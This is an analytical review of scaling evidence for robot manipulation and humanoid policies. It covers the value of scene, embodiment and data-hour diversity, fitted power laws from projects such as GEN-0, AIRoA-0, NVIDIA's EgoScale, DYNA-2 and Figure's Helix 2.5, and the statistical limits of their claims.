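Variety of scenes also seems to matter more than variety of skills in pretraining. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three pretraining sets of equal size from a collection of over a million demonstrations, all by one type of robot. After identical fine-tuning on four tasks, the average score was 0.33 for the set with few scenes, 0.36 for the set with few but relevant skills, and 0.46 for a random sample of the whole collection. In tests with new objects and surroundings, the random sample scored 0.13 higher than the set with few scenes and 0.08 higher than the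 set with few skills.

Differences between demonstrators can make a policy worse. Two people may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, and a policy that predicts actions over a fixed length of time has to learn two different action sequences for the same image. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to a consistent speed for each situation, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, which they equate with having 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Lin and colleagues likewise advise collectors to agree on how they do a task and how long they take. The most useful dataset may therefore show similar technique across many kitchens.

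### More robot bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on more robot bodies lets a policy control robots it was not trained on. The team used a program to generate 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying limb length, number of knees and joint range. They trained a separate expert controller for each robot by trial and error, which took over 2 trillion simulated steps. A single policy was then trained to imitate the experts, using 2 billion recorded steps and a description of each robot's joints.

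The researchers kept a fifth of the bodies for testing and trained on between 5% and 100% of the rest. Within each type of robot, using all the training bodies could double the reward on unfamiliar ones. The reward measures how well a robot follows commands to walk and turn. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots, but continued for humanoids, which are harder to balance. With just 5% of the bodies, recording more steps stopped helping after about a fourfold increase. The policy trained on every body then controlled two real Unitree robots without further training. The four-legged Go2 walked steadily over grass, gravel and cobblestones, and walked with a stable limp when the researchers restricted one knee. The humanoid H1 also walked, but less well.

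As in Lin and colleagues' study, more data from a small, fixed set of conditions soon stopped helping, while more conditions continued to help. The resemblance doesn't extend to the form of the curve, because Ai and colleagues fitted no exponent, and a reward has no fixed maximum from which to measure a gap. Their demonstrators were simulated controllers, which produced data without human labour, and the task was walking on flat ground. The test bodies also came from the same generator as the training bodies, and the policy received a description of each, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen receives no description of the room. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), another simulation study, also found better results on new bodies as the number of training robots rose from 25 to 100, but the rate of improvement depended on the learning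 method.

The largest manipulation test so far, *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), trained one policy on about a million simulated demonstrations from some 800,000 different arms. The policy succeeded in 63.0% of attempts on unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes. With half the training arms, the success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower, and with an eighth it was 26.8 points lower. Across those three results, the failure rate falls as the number of arms grows, with an exponent of about 0.26, much less steeply than the gap fell with new places and objects. Because there was little more than one demonstration per arm, removing arms also removed demonstrations, and the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from each.

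On two real arms absent from its training, the policy succeeded in 14 of 20 and 13 of 20 attempts at moving an object. A comparison policy, trained on the same simulated demonstrations but without the description of each arm's joints, succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts on the first arm and none on the second, whose proportions were unusual for the training set. To control an unusual arm, a policy evidently needed information about that arm as well as training on a variety of bodies.

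A team that can record some demonstrations on its new robot may need fewer types of robot in its pretraining data. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on a single type of robot with one pretrained on a public collection covering 22 types. They fine-tuned both for a simulated arm that only the public collection included. With 125 demonstrations per task, the model pretrained on the public collection was slightly ahead. The two were level at 250, and beyond that the single-robot model led. The single-robot model also scored higher on a real two-armed robot, averaging 0.43 to the other's 0.38. Its pretraining data came from AgiBot, where several of the researchers work. That data was also recorded more uniformly, so the comparison reflects data quality as well as the number of robot types.

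## Pretraining on hours of hand-held gripper and robot data

Lin and colleagues trained a new policy for every task, but robot companies would rather pretrain one large model for many tasks. They care about how much another hour of pretraining data helps with a task the model has not yet learned. Generalist published a scaling curve for this in November 2025 for its model GEN-0. Several other groups have followed, and all found that more data helps, but some of their curves are much steeper than others.

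### The GEN-0 experiment

Generalist had 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Its researchers pretrained copies of the model on different subsets of this data, then post-trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The pretraining data and the task data did not overlap, because different people had recorded them in different places.

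Copies of the model pretrained on more data had lower prediction error on all 16 task sets. Generalist found that the error after post-training on a given task set followed a power law in the number of pretraining recordings, provided the model was large enough.

Generalist also compared the policies on real robots in blind tests. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, the policies with more pretraining data succeeded more often on average. Task data still mattered after pretraining. The best policies used the full pretraining dataset and all of the more than 550 hours of available task data.

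The text of the announcement gives no exponent for the scaling law, no value for the constant Dc, no subset sizes and no number of robot trials, and Generalist did not release the data points behind its charts. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text whether doubling the data cuts the error by 20% or by 2%, or whether another curve would fit equally well. The text also gives too little information to check Generalist's forecast of the error after a billion recorded action sequences.

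Generalist also has a financial interest in the result, since a dependable curve helps justify paying for more data. It raised $400 million in June 2026 and about another $198 million in August, according to *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

### An open version of the experiment

Wu, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *AIRoA-0*, ran a very similar experiment and published the equation. Their project, which a Japanese government agency commissioned, collected 16,151 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, covering well over a hundred tasks. They pretrained the same model on 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. After 100,000 training steps, they post-trained each version on 16 task sets, using demonstrations that none of the pretraining runs had included. The average error on held-out demonstrations of those tasks was

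L(D) = 0.063·D^(−0.035)

where D is the number of hours of pretraining data. The fit is close (R² = 0.98), and the version with the least data had the highest error on every task set. But the exponent is tiny. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 2.4%, and going from 1,000 to 16,000 hours cut it by about 9%. Taken literally, the equation means that halving the error would require about 400 million times as much data.

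The equation has no term for irreducible error, which is probably a serious omission for a model trained by flow matching. During training, the program mixes random noise into a recorded action sequence, and the network must predict the direction from the mixture to the recording. Many recordings could have produced the same mixture, so even a perfect network would have some error.

According to the equation, the total error fell from about 0.049 to 0.045. If the unavoidable error were 0.040, the part that training can reduce would have fallen by almost half, with an exponent of about 0.24. The resulting curve would stay within 1% of the published one over the whole tested range, and five points are hardly enough to distinguish them.

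The design may also understate the value of data, because every version trained for the same number of steps. Each version processed about 205 million examples in 100,000 steps. At 20 recorded instants per second, the smallest dataset contains about 73 million instants, so the version trained on it went through its data roughly three times, while the version with all the data processed less than a fifth of it. Three passes probably did little harm, if robot models tolerate repetition as well as language models do. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a scaling law for repeated data closely matched the errors of a robot model trained repeatedly on the same pick-and-place recordings. With longer training, the AIRoA-0 version with the smallest dataset would probably have fallen further behind, since the versions with more data kept improving for longer during pretraining.

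All five versions started from the public π0.5 model, which was already trained on robot data. This shared pretraining probably also flattened the curve.

*HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper curve with hand-held recordings, but its curve tracks something different, the error of one model at intervals during a single pass through 4,000 hours of data. The error on held-out recordings fell by 61%, following a power law plus irreducible error with an exponent of 0.268. On ten tasks absent from the pretraining data, it fell by 41%, with an exponent of 0.095.

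The points in that experiment come from a single training run, and the horizontal axis shows how much data the model had processed at each point. Training programs usually draw recordings in random order, so even an early version of the model would have seen a wide range of the dataset's places and tasks. A company that had collected only 400 hours would have had less variety. Wei and colleagues say that their fit does not measure the effect of dataset size. Their exponent of 0.268 therefore doesn't contradict the 0.035 from AIRoA-0, and neither exponent predicts how much a company's model would improve with another 10,000 hours of data.

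*UniWAM* (2026) reports a third form of curve, from an experiment with 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of human video. It describes the fall in prediction error as "log-linear" in the total number of hours.

### More hours and higher success rates

Xiaomi has published some of the clearest results on how pretraining data affects success on real robots. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of hand-held gripper data. They post-trained each version identically, mostly on recordings from Xiaomi's own robots, and tested it on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, so the tests were zero-shot only in the sense that the locations and particular objects were new.

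A version with no pretraining on actions succeeded in 26% of attempts. The success rate was 53% with 2,500 hours of pretraining data and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points.

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which is consistent with a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, where each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the failures. The last doubling cut the rate from 31% to 25%, which gives almost the same exponent, so the shrinking gains in percentage points do not show that the curve is levelling off. Guo and colleagues did not fit a power law or any other equation, and there are too few data points to establish one.

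They also don't give the number of attempts behind these percentages. In another robot test they made ten attempts per task. If they did the same here, each success rate comes from 40 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the best version runs from about 59% to 87%. Chance could then easily explain the gain from the last doubling, but not the gain from pretraining as a whole.

The prediction errors from pretraining are harder to use. In the two smallest runs, the error on held-out recordings fell and then rose, a sign of overfitting, and the team stopped both runs early, so these models had less training as well as less data. A curve through all four errors would combine two models that had started to overfit with two that were still improving.

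The team limited this experiment to 20,000 hours to save computing power, so it does not cover Xiaomi's headline figure of more than 100,000 hours. If the failure rate continued to fall with an exponent of 0.3, pretraining on 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85% on the four jobs. Xiaomi did pretrain a model on that much data and could have tested such a forecast, but the paper reports no result for that model on the same jobs. Success rose steadily in the experiment, as Xiaomi Robotics' web page *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) says. The page also calls the rise predictable, but neither it nor the paper contains a prediction that the team made in advance and then checked.

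In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with teleoperated robots instead of hand-held grippers. They pretrained LingBot-VLA, a model from the robotics company Robbyant, on data from nine types of two-armed robot. As they increased this data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, both the success rate and the average share of each task completed rose on 25 tasks. Three types of robot showed broadly the same trend, with no sign of levelling off. The team did not fit an equation and reports the individual results only in a chart.

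This trend may rest on far more trials than Xiaomi's. If the team followed its usual procedure of 15 attempts per task on each robot, it made 1,125 attempts for each amount of data. But on the full benchmark of 100 tasks, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only about 17% of attempts, compared with 13% for π0.5. A policy that fails this often has plenty of room to improve, so continued gains at 20,000 hours are weak evidence of where the curve will flatten.

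Progress can also speed up as training data grows. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the research team at the robot maker AgiBot tested a model that predicts what the cameras will see next and then works out the actions that would lead there. On 100 real tasks with unfamiliar scenes and objects, without fine-tuning for any of them, the model's success rate was 17.1% after training on 300 hours of robot data, 22.6% after 1,200, 27.3% after 5,000 and 44.1% after 30,000. A power law fitted to the first three failure rates predicts a success rate of only about 33% at 30,000 hours.

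A forecast based on the smaller runs would have badly underestimated the benefit of collecting the other 25,000 hours. It is unclear whether the extra hours caused the jump, because the runs were not matched for computing power. The AgiBot team also found that success at a skill correlated strongly with how well the training data covered it (r = 0.80), so the largest dataset may have included more of what the tests required.

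The table compares the five studies with the most complete published accounts.

| Study | Pretraining data | Measure | Points | Fitted law | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Subsets of 270,000 hours, sizes not stated | Error after post-training, success rate | Not stated | Power law, exponent not stated | None |
| AIRoA-0 | 1,009 to 16,151 hours | Error after post-training | 5 | Power law, exponent 0.035 | None |
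| HiFi-UMI | Progress through 4,000 hours | Error during pretraining | Several, from one run | Power law plus irreducible error, exponent 0.268 | None |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Error during pretraining, success rate | 4, plus one without pretraining | Trend only | None |
| LingBot-VLA | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success rate, partial completion | Shown only in a chart | Trend only | None |

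None of these teams reports an extrapolation test, although each could have attempted one.

### Which hours count

Generalist also compared different kinds of recordings by pretraining models on eight datasets from three outside suppliers, then post-training them on ten sets of long tasks. Some datasets contained recordings of specific tasks, some contained people doing whatever they liked, and others fell in between. On tasks requiring dexterity, prediction error was 4.6% higher with the worst dataset than with the best. On the other two groups of tasks, which tested workplace applications and generalisation, the gap was just under 4%.

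Generalist concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. The comparison shows that the source and type of data matter, but Generalist doesn't report in the announcement whether the eight datasets were the same size, so the comparison can't show how much source and type matter relative to volume. The announcement also doesn't include how much the errors would vary if Generalist trained on the same dataset twice.

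The amount of data needed to close the 4.6% gap depends on GEN-0's missing exponent. If GEN-0's error fell as slowly as AIRoA-0's, it would take about 3.6 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.2, it would take 1.25 times as much.

Combining two types of recording from the same supplier gave a higher prediction error than either type alone on all three groups of tasks, which is hard to explain by the volume of data. The combination did better than either type alone on a second measure of error, so which dataset is better depends on the measure.

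How useful an hour of data is also depends on whether it was collected with hand-held grippers or robots. Wei and colleagues post-trained three existing models on four tasks, using either hand-held gripper recordings or teleoperated robot recordings. Overall success rates differed by no more than about 3 percentage points, but with 160 attempts per policy, the study could have missed a real difference of 10 points.

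The hand-held policies needed about 3,200 demonstrations per task, or 10 to 20 hours, while the teleoperated ones used about 300, or 3 to 7 hours. An hour of teleoperation therefore seems to have been more useful, perhaps because the team recorded it in the room where the tests took place. But each usable teleoperated demonstration took several times as long to obtain as a hand-held one, because people had to reset the scene, supervise the robot and deal with hardware faults. Hand-held data could therefore still be more cost-effective.

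Pretraining on hand-held recordings reduced the need for task data. After pretraining on 4,000 hours of these recordings, one of the models succeeded in 69% of attempts at the four tasks, compared with 51% for the same model without that pretraining. The 95% interval for the gain is about 8 to 29 percentage points. At inserting a remote control into a box, the pretrained model did better with 800 demonstrations than the model without that pretraining did with 3,200.

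Lin and colleagues' results on places and objects raise the question of how researchers chose the subsets of data behind all these curves. An eighth of a dataset can mean an eighth of the places or an eighth of the recordings from every place. The published accounts of GEN-0, AIRoA-0, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and LingBot-VLA do not specify which. If the researchers picked recordings at random, even the smallest subset probably included most of the places and tasks, so the curves would understate the value of recording in new ones.

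Some of the datasets already contain many hours of recording per scene. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours cover more than 1,700 "scenarios", or at most 59 hours each on average. Wei and colleagues have collected more than 20,000 hours in over 480 scenes, or about 42 hours each. Lin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations stopped being useful after about 50 per place and object, which is less than an hour of recording for a short task. The larger datasets include many tasks in each scene, so many more hours can be useful, but nobody has measured how many.

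### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings. The company said that neither GEN-1 nor GEN-0 had used robot data in pretraining, and that the recordings came from people using low-cost wearable devices. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. On three tasks that both models attempted, the average success rate rose from 64% for GEN-0 to 99% for GEN-1.

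The amount of data had slightly less than doubled. That would cut the prediction error by about 6% with a scaling exponent of 0.1, and by only 17% even with an exponent of 0.3. Small reductions in error can sometimes make a large difference to success, but Generalist AI lists many other changes. It used more computing power, improved its pretraining and post-training methods, let the model learn from its own attempts, added human guidance, and changed how the model generates actions on the robot. The announcement does not give the contribution of each change or include a new curve of error against data.

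When Generalist announced GEN-1.5 in August 2026, the model had been pretraining for more than eight months. A chart shows its prediction error on held-out recordings still falling across three phases of training, and Generalist says it does not yet see where the curve will level off. The announcement doesn't give the total hours of data. During those months, the model processed more data and used more computing power, and engineers also changed its architecture and training algorithm. Generalist credits some of those changes with sudden improvements.

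The GEN-1.5 chart is good evidence that Generalist's whole development effort was still producing gains after eight months, but it is not a data scaling curve. Generalist could isolate the effect of the data by training the latest architecture on the 270,000 hours it had in November 2025, using the same amount of computing power, and comparing the results, but it has not published such a comparison.

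## Pretraining on hours of human video

A head-worn camera can record people doing jobs they would have done anyway, so it can be used in many more places than a hand-held gripper. The 20,854 hours of video behind NVIDIA's EgoScale model cover 9,869 scenes, or about two hours per scene, compared with about 42 in HiFi-UMI. Lin and colleagues' policies gained a lot from new places, so there is good reason to expect human video to help. But the video contains no robots, and a model could become very good at predicting how human hands move without getting better at controlling a robot.

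### From a person's hand to a robot's joints

NVIDIA's method for turning video into action data starts with the camera, which moves with the wearer's head. One program works out the camera's position in the room for each frame, and another estimates 21 points on each hand relative to the camera. Together they give the path of the wrist through the room. The training data then express each wrist pose (position and orientation) relative to the pose at the start of the action sequence:

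ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ W(t)

W(0) is the starting pose and W(t) is the pose t steps later. Reaching 20 centimetres forward gives the same numbers at a sink as at a workbench, and a robot can make the same movement with its own wrist.

Fingers are harder because robot fingers differ from human ones in length and in how they bend. NVIDIA uses an optimisation program to find the joint angles of a particular 22-joint robot hand that best reproduce the 21 points within the joints' limits. The team also tried two simpler methods. When it trained on wrist motion alone, robots often gripped tools too weakly or closed their hands too early. When it trained on fingertip positions and converted them to joint angles afterwards, small position errors led to implausible hand shapes and lost grips. Training directly on joint angles gave the most consistent results across the tasks.

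A two-fingered gripper resembles a hand even less. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with such grippers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They used the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a substitute for the gripper's position and orientation. They did not estimate how far open the hand was, because that is hard to judge while it is holding something, so their model had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

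Robot makers can also reduce the mismatch by building robots more like people. Jason Ma, a co-founder of Dyna Robotics, argues in an interview with the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *对话Dyna Robotics*, that the more human the robot's shape, the better the transfer. Dyna chose a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, leaving out legs and dexterous hands for now. The difference between hands and grippers hardly matters for walking around a room. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered spaces, following conversational instructions.

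Some models avoid most of the hand tracking by learning to predict how the video continues. *DreamDojo*, which trains on 44,000 hours of human video, replaces scarce action labels with codes that the model infers from the video. This lets the model train on much more video, but it still has to learn how those codes correspond to a real robot's motors.

NVIDIA found that a small amount of matched data helps with that last step. Between pretraining and post-training, the team added about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, covering 344 tabletop tasks filmed with the same camera arrangement. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an average score of 88%. Models trained without the pretraining video or without the matched data failed at this. The scaling experiment described next left out the matched data so that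 only the amount of human video varied.

### Error on human hands

NVIDIA pretrained its model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. It measured the error on 2,000 held-out videos by drawing 16 predictions from the model at each of 20 moments, averaging them and taking the squared difference from the tracked wrist and hand motion. The models with 1,000 and 2,000 hours overfitted, so the team used the lowest error each model reached. The five results lie almost exactly on a straight line against the logarithm of the data (R² = 0.9983):

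L(D) = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002.

The high R² does not establish that the curve is a straight line, because a power law with an exponent of about 0.16 stays within 1.4% of the line over the whole range of the data. At a million hours, the error would be 0.003 on the line and 0.008 on the power law. The line also reaches zero error at roughly 3 million hours, so the actual curve must bend before then. NVIDIA sees room for further gains but makes no numerical forecast beyond its data.

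In two later projects, error also fell approximately in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data. *Motus2* (2026) found this for the lowest error with 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras, which gives depth as well as an image. *λ0* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model for a walking humanoid on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a dataset. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that going from 5% to 100% of the data reduced error by 35.5% on a representative held-out set and by 40.6% on one with cleaner labels. NVIDIA's formula gives a reduction of about 37% for the same twentyfold increase.

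That agreement is impressive given the different datasets and models, although λ0 followed NVIDIA's method of analysis. λ0's two held-out sets differed in label quality but had slopes within 2.7% of each other, which suggests that poor hand tracking has little effect on the rate of improvement. The held-out recordings in *Motus2* only had to be separate from the training recordings, so they could still show places and tasks seen in training.

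These curves are much steeper than the one in AIRoA-0. Part of the difference probably comes from how the error is measured. NVIDIA averages several finished predictions before comparing them with the recording, which removes much of the random noise that flow matching adds. NVIDIA also measures the error on the kind of data used in pretraining, whereas AIRoA-0 measures it after every model has trained on the same task data.

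### Success on real robots

NVIDIA also post-trained each of the five models on five robot tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The robot was a wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands. Each task had 100 robot demonstrations, except the shirt task, which had 20. The average task completion score rose with each increase in human video, from 0.30 after 1,000 hours to 0.71 after 20,000.

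The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Picking up the tongs alone earns 0.4 points. Even so, the gap to a perfect score shrank by more than half, from 0.70 to 0.29. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, similar to the one for Xiaomi's failure rate. NVIDIA trained two copies of each policy and usually gave each copy ten attempts per task, so each average comes from roughly 100 attempts. That is enough to establish the overall gain, but probably not the exact shape of the curve.

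NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between the error on human hands and the robot's score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only five models and both measures improve as the hours increase. Any two quantities that improve with hours will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. A better test would compare models trained on the same number of hours but with different errors.

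*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) separates the effect of human video from that of extra training more clearly. It compares models trained with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the robot data, the simulated data and the number of training steps the same, so smaller sets of video were repeated more often. On four real tasks, with 20 attempts per task, both the success rate and the partial score rose with each increase in video. With 80 attempts per model, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points, so no single increase is strong evidence. But if human video made no difference, the chance of the five success rates falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

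### A million hours in DYNA-2

The largest range so far comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced its DYNA-2 model in August 2026. The model predicts both the next video frame and the next action, according to Electronics For You's *humanoid robots learn physical skills from human videos*. Dyna Robotics calls its result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data", though NVIDIA published its curve six months earlier.

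Topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that Dyna trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. Before training them on any robot data, Dyna tested each version on 39 tasks with two types of two-armed robot, and every score improved as the amount of video increased. Dyna then post-trained the versions on robot data for a separate set of 14 tasks, and their overall scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively.

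The gains continued over a thousandfold increase in video, but they were small relative to the amount added. The gap to a perfect score fell from 80% to 47%, an exponent of about 0.08. At that rate, halving the remaining gap would take about 6,000 times as much video, and going from a million hours to the 10 million that Dyna wants to reach next would raise the score only to about 61%. NVIDIA's robot scores rose much faster. The two companies used different tasks, robots and scoring, so comparing the exponents is not a reliable way to judge which method makes better use of video.

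Dyna's four scores allow a rough extrapolation test. A power law fitted to the first three gaps predicts a score of 53% at a million hours, which matches the reported score. The match is partly luck, because the same curve misses the three earlier scores by up to 4 percentage points, and a straight line through those scores predicts 56%. The overall score also hides very uneven progress on individual tasks. For example, the robot failed completely at turning a key in a lockbox until the last increase in hours, when its success rate rose to 90%.

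Dyna, the robot maker that reported these results, chose the tests itself. According to gmagazine, Dyna has not announced a public release of the model, so outside researchers cannot run the 14 tasks on it.

### Figure's forecast and its thirty homes

Figure, a humanoid robot company, reported a forecast and a large real-world test in September 2026. Figure pretrained its model, Helix 2.5, from random parameters on Index, the company's own collection of human video. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the collection has 116 different environments per 1,000 hours, or about nine hours per environment. Index is less varied than NVIDIA's collection, if the two companies count environments the same way, but more varied than the hand-held datasets.

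For the forecast, Figure trained four models on nested parts of Index, with each part twice the size of the one before, and kept the model size and the later robot training the same. It then measured each model's error in predicting the robot's next action, which is more relevant to a robot maker than the error on human hands. According to Tencent Tech's report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, before the run on the most data, Figure predicted its error from the smaller runs. The prediction missed by 0.54% of the change in error between the smallest and largest datasets.

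Measuring the miss against the total change makes the forecast look more accurate, because Figure already knew most of that change from the first three runs. If each doubling reduced the error by the same amount, the miss was about 1.6% of the reduction that Figure had to predict, which is still very accurate. On a curve as steep as NVIDIA's, a straight line and a power law fitted to the first three points would differ at the fourth by about 5% of the total change, so a miss of 0.54% can help to rule out some equations. But the forecast went only one doubling beyond the fitted runs.

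Figure then rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots make beds, fold towels and pick up toys. It calls the test zero-shot, meaning that the homes and objects were new to the model. Figure had already trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere, using robot data, and made one fixed version for each task. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the towels, toys and bedding did not appear in the task data. The evaluation was blind, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports, and an attempt counted only if the robot completed everything without a human stepping in for safety.

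The counts below come from *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). The intervals treat the attempts as independent.

| Task | Requirement | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Pillows and cover in place, bed covered | 94 of 140 | 67% | 59% to 74% |
| Towels | Four folded and put in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% | 54% to 70% |
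| Toys | All 13 to 15 put in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% | 32% to 48% |
| All | | 237 of 420 | 56% | 52% to 61% |

However, attempts in the same home are probably correlated. With an average of 14 attempts per home and a correlation of 0.1, the overall interval would widen to about 49–64%.

A control model with the same architecture and task data, but no pretraining on human video, succeeded in about 9% of attempts. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the control was weak because it started from random parameters and had to learn to process images from the task data alone, an approach that also failed for Lin and colleagues. Figure built its previous model, Helix 02, on a pretrained vision-language model, and a control built that way would probably have done better.

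Index also contains recordings of the three tasks. Figure says that each makes up at most 1.90% of it, but in a collection the size of NVIDIA's, 1.90% would be about 400 hours. The result is good evidence that human video helps a robot do familiar tasks in unfamiliar homes, but not that it helps with tasks the model has never encountered.

Figure compared the robot's success only with and without the pretraining. The four-point curve plots prediction error rather than success, and the test in 30 homes does not show how many more beds the robot would make if Figure doubled the video again.

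### The dispute over 56%

Tony Zhao, who led the 2023 work on predicting actions in chunks and now runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Helix 2.5 failed in 183 of its 420 attempts, and failures in a home could break glassware or hurt children and pets. Sunday's model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help.

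As 极客公园 points out, the two rates are not comparable, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. If Figure's robot had the same chance of success with each towel, independently of the others, it would need a rate of about 89% per towel to complete 62% of the sets. Sunday's rate of 99.1% would give about 96% for four garments in a row. The way of counting explains part of the gap, but Figure's robot would still have failed about twelve times as often per item. Some of the rest may come from the unfamiliar homes and from having to control the whole body. Zhao's objection about reliability therefore stands. Figure's robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes.

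Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the robot motion-control company Synapticon, welcomed the publication of the success rates but said they prove that imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises if it works every time in a new place. 极客公园 replies that completing long whole-body tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes is clear progress for a humanoid, and that Figure did not have to collect new data in each home. Figure's supporters can also argue that more video and computing power would reduce the failures.

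Ensslen's definition combines generalisation and reliability, which the experiment can partly separate. If unfamiliar homes were the main cause of failure, the robot should do much better in a place where it had trained. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had learned the same tasks from data recorded at the test site. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in the 30 new homes with half as much task data. The comparison isn't conclusive because the models differ, but it suggests that many of the failures come from the difficulty of the tasks, which would make Helix 2.5 unreliable rather than unable to generalise. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, also posted about four hours of video from the homes, so outsiders can see some of the attempts.

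### A threshold in robot pretraining

Kareer and colleagues tested a different use of human video and found that its value depended on the robot data a model had already learned from. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks and added the video during fine-tuning, mixed in equal parts with robot data for the most similar tasks. Each test included something that appeared only in the human video. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed them being sorted by colour.

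Starting from the fully pretrained π0.5 model, the human video helped on all four jobs.

| Job | What only the human video showed | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment with models whose robot pretraining data covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and with a sixth version that added data from other kinds of robot. Models at 0% and 25% did not benefit from human video. The gains were substantial at 75% and 100%, and larger still with the other robots included. For the dresser, the video gave no benefit up to the 50% level and may have made the policy worse. Kareer and colleagues conclude that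 transfer emerges once the variety of pretraining passes a "critical threshold".

Physical Intelligence suggests that the gains depend on how the model represents what it sees. With no robot pretraining, the model's internal activity for human video and for robot video forms separate groups, so learning about one has little effect on the other. The groups overlap more as pretraining becomes more varied, which Physical Intelligence attributes entirely to the larger and more varied robot data from other tasks. The overlap and the gains appear together, which fits the explanation, but the experiment did not change one while holding the other fixed.

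The threshold does not apply to every use of human video. Helix 2.5 had no robot data in its pretraining and still benefited greatly from human video, as did NVIDIA's model. Both learned from far more than 14 hours of video and then trained on robot data for the test tasks. A large and varied video collection may provide the general experience that Kareer and colleagues' models got from robots. The threshold's exact position is also uncertain, and a gradual improvement could look sudden, because the study tested only four jobs and the levels of pretraining were far apart.

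Extrapolating a smooth trend is risky because the trend can depend on something the experiment held fixed. A company that tested human video with models at the 0% and 25% levels would have measured a flat line and predicted no benefit from human video at any scale. Extrapolation can also overestimate the benefit. Figure measured its smooth curve with one model size and one set of robot data, and a company with a different robot or much less task data might not get the same return from doubling its video. A forecast for human video therefore needs to specify the robot data that will go with it, and small runs can miss a benefit that appears only when that data becomes more varied.

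## Model size, training compute and architecture

Figure measured its curve for human video with only one model size, so the curve can't be used to compare training on more video with training a larger model on the same video. Language model developers make this comparison through compute-optimal scaling, which means finding the model size and amount of data that give the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation. Researchers have done the same for imitation learning in video games and driving. Their error curves look much like those for language, but the best model size depends heavily on the task and on how the network receives its images. For robot arms, most of the published evidence comes from comparing a few model sizes.

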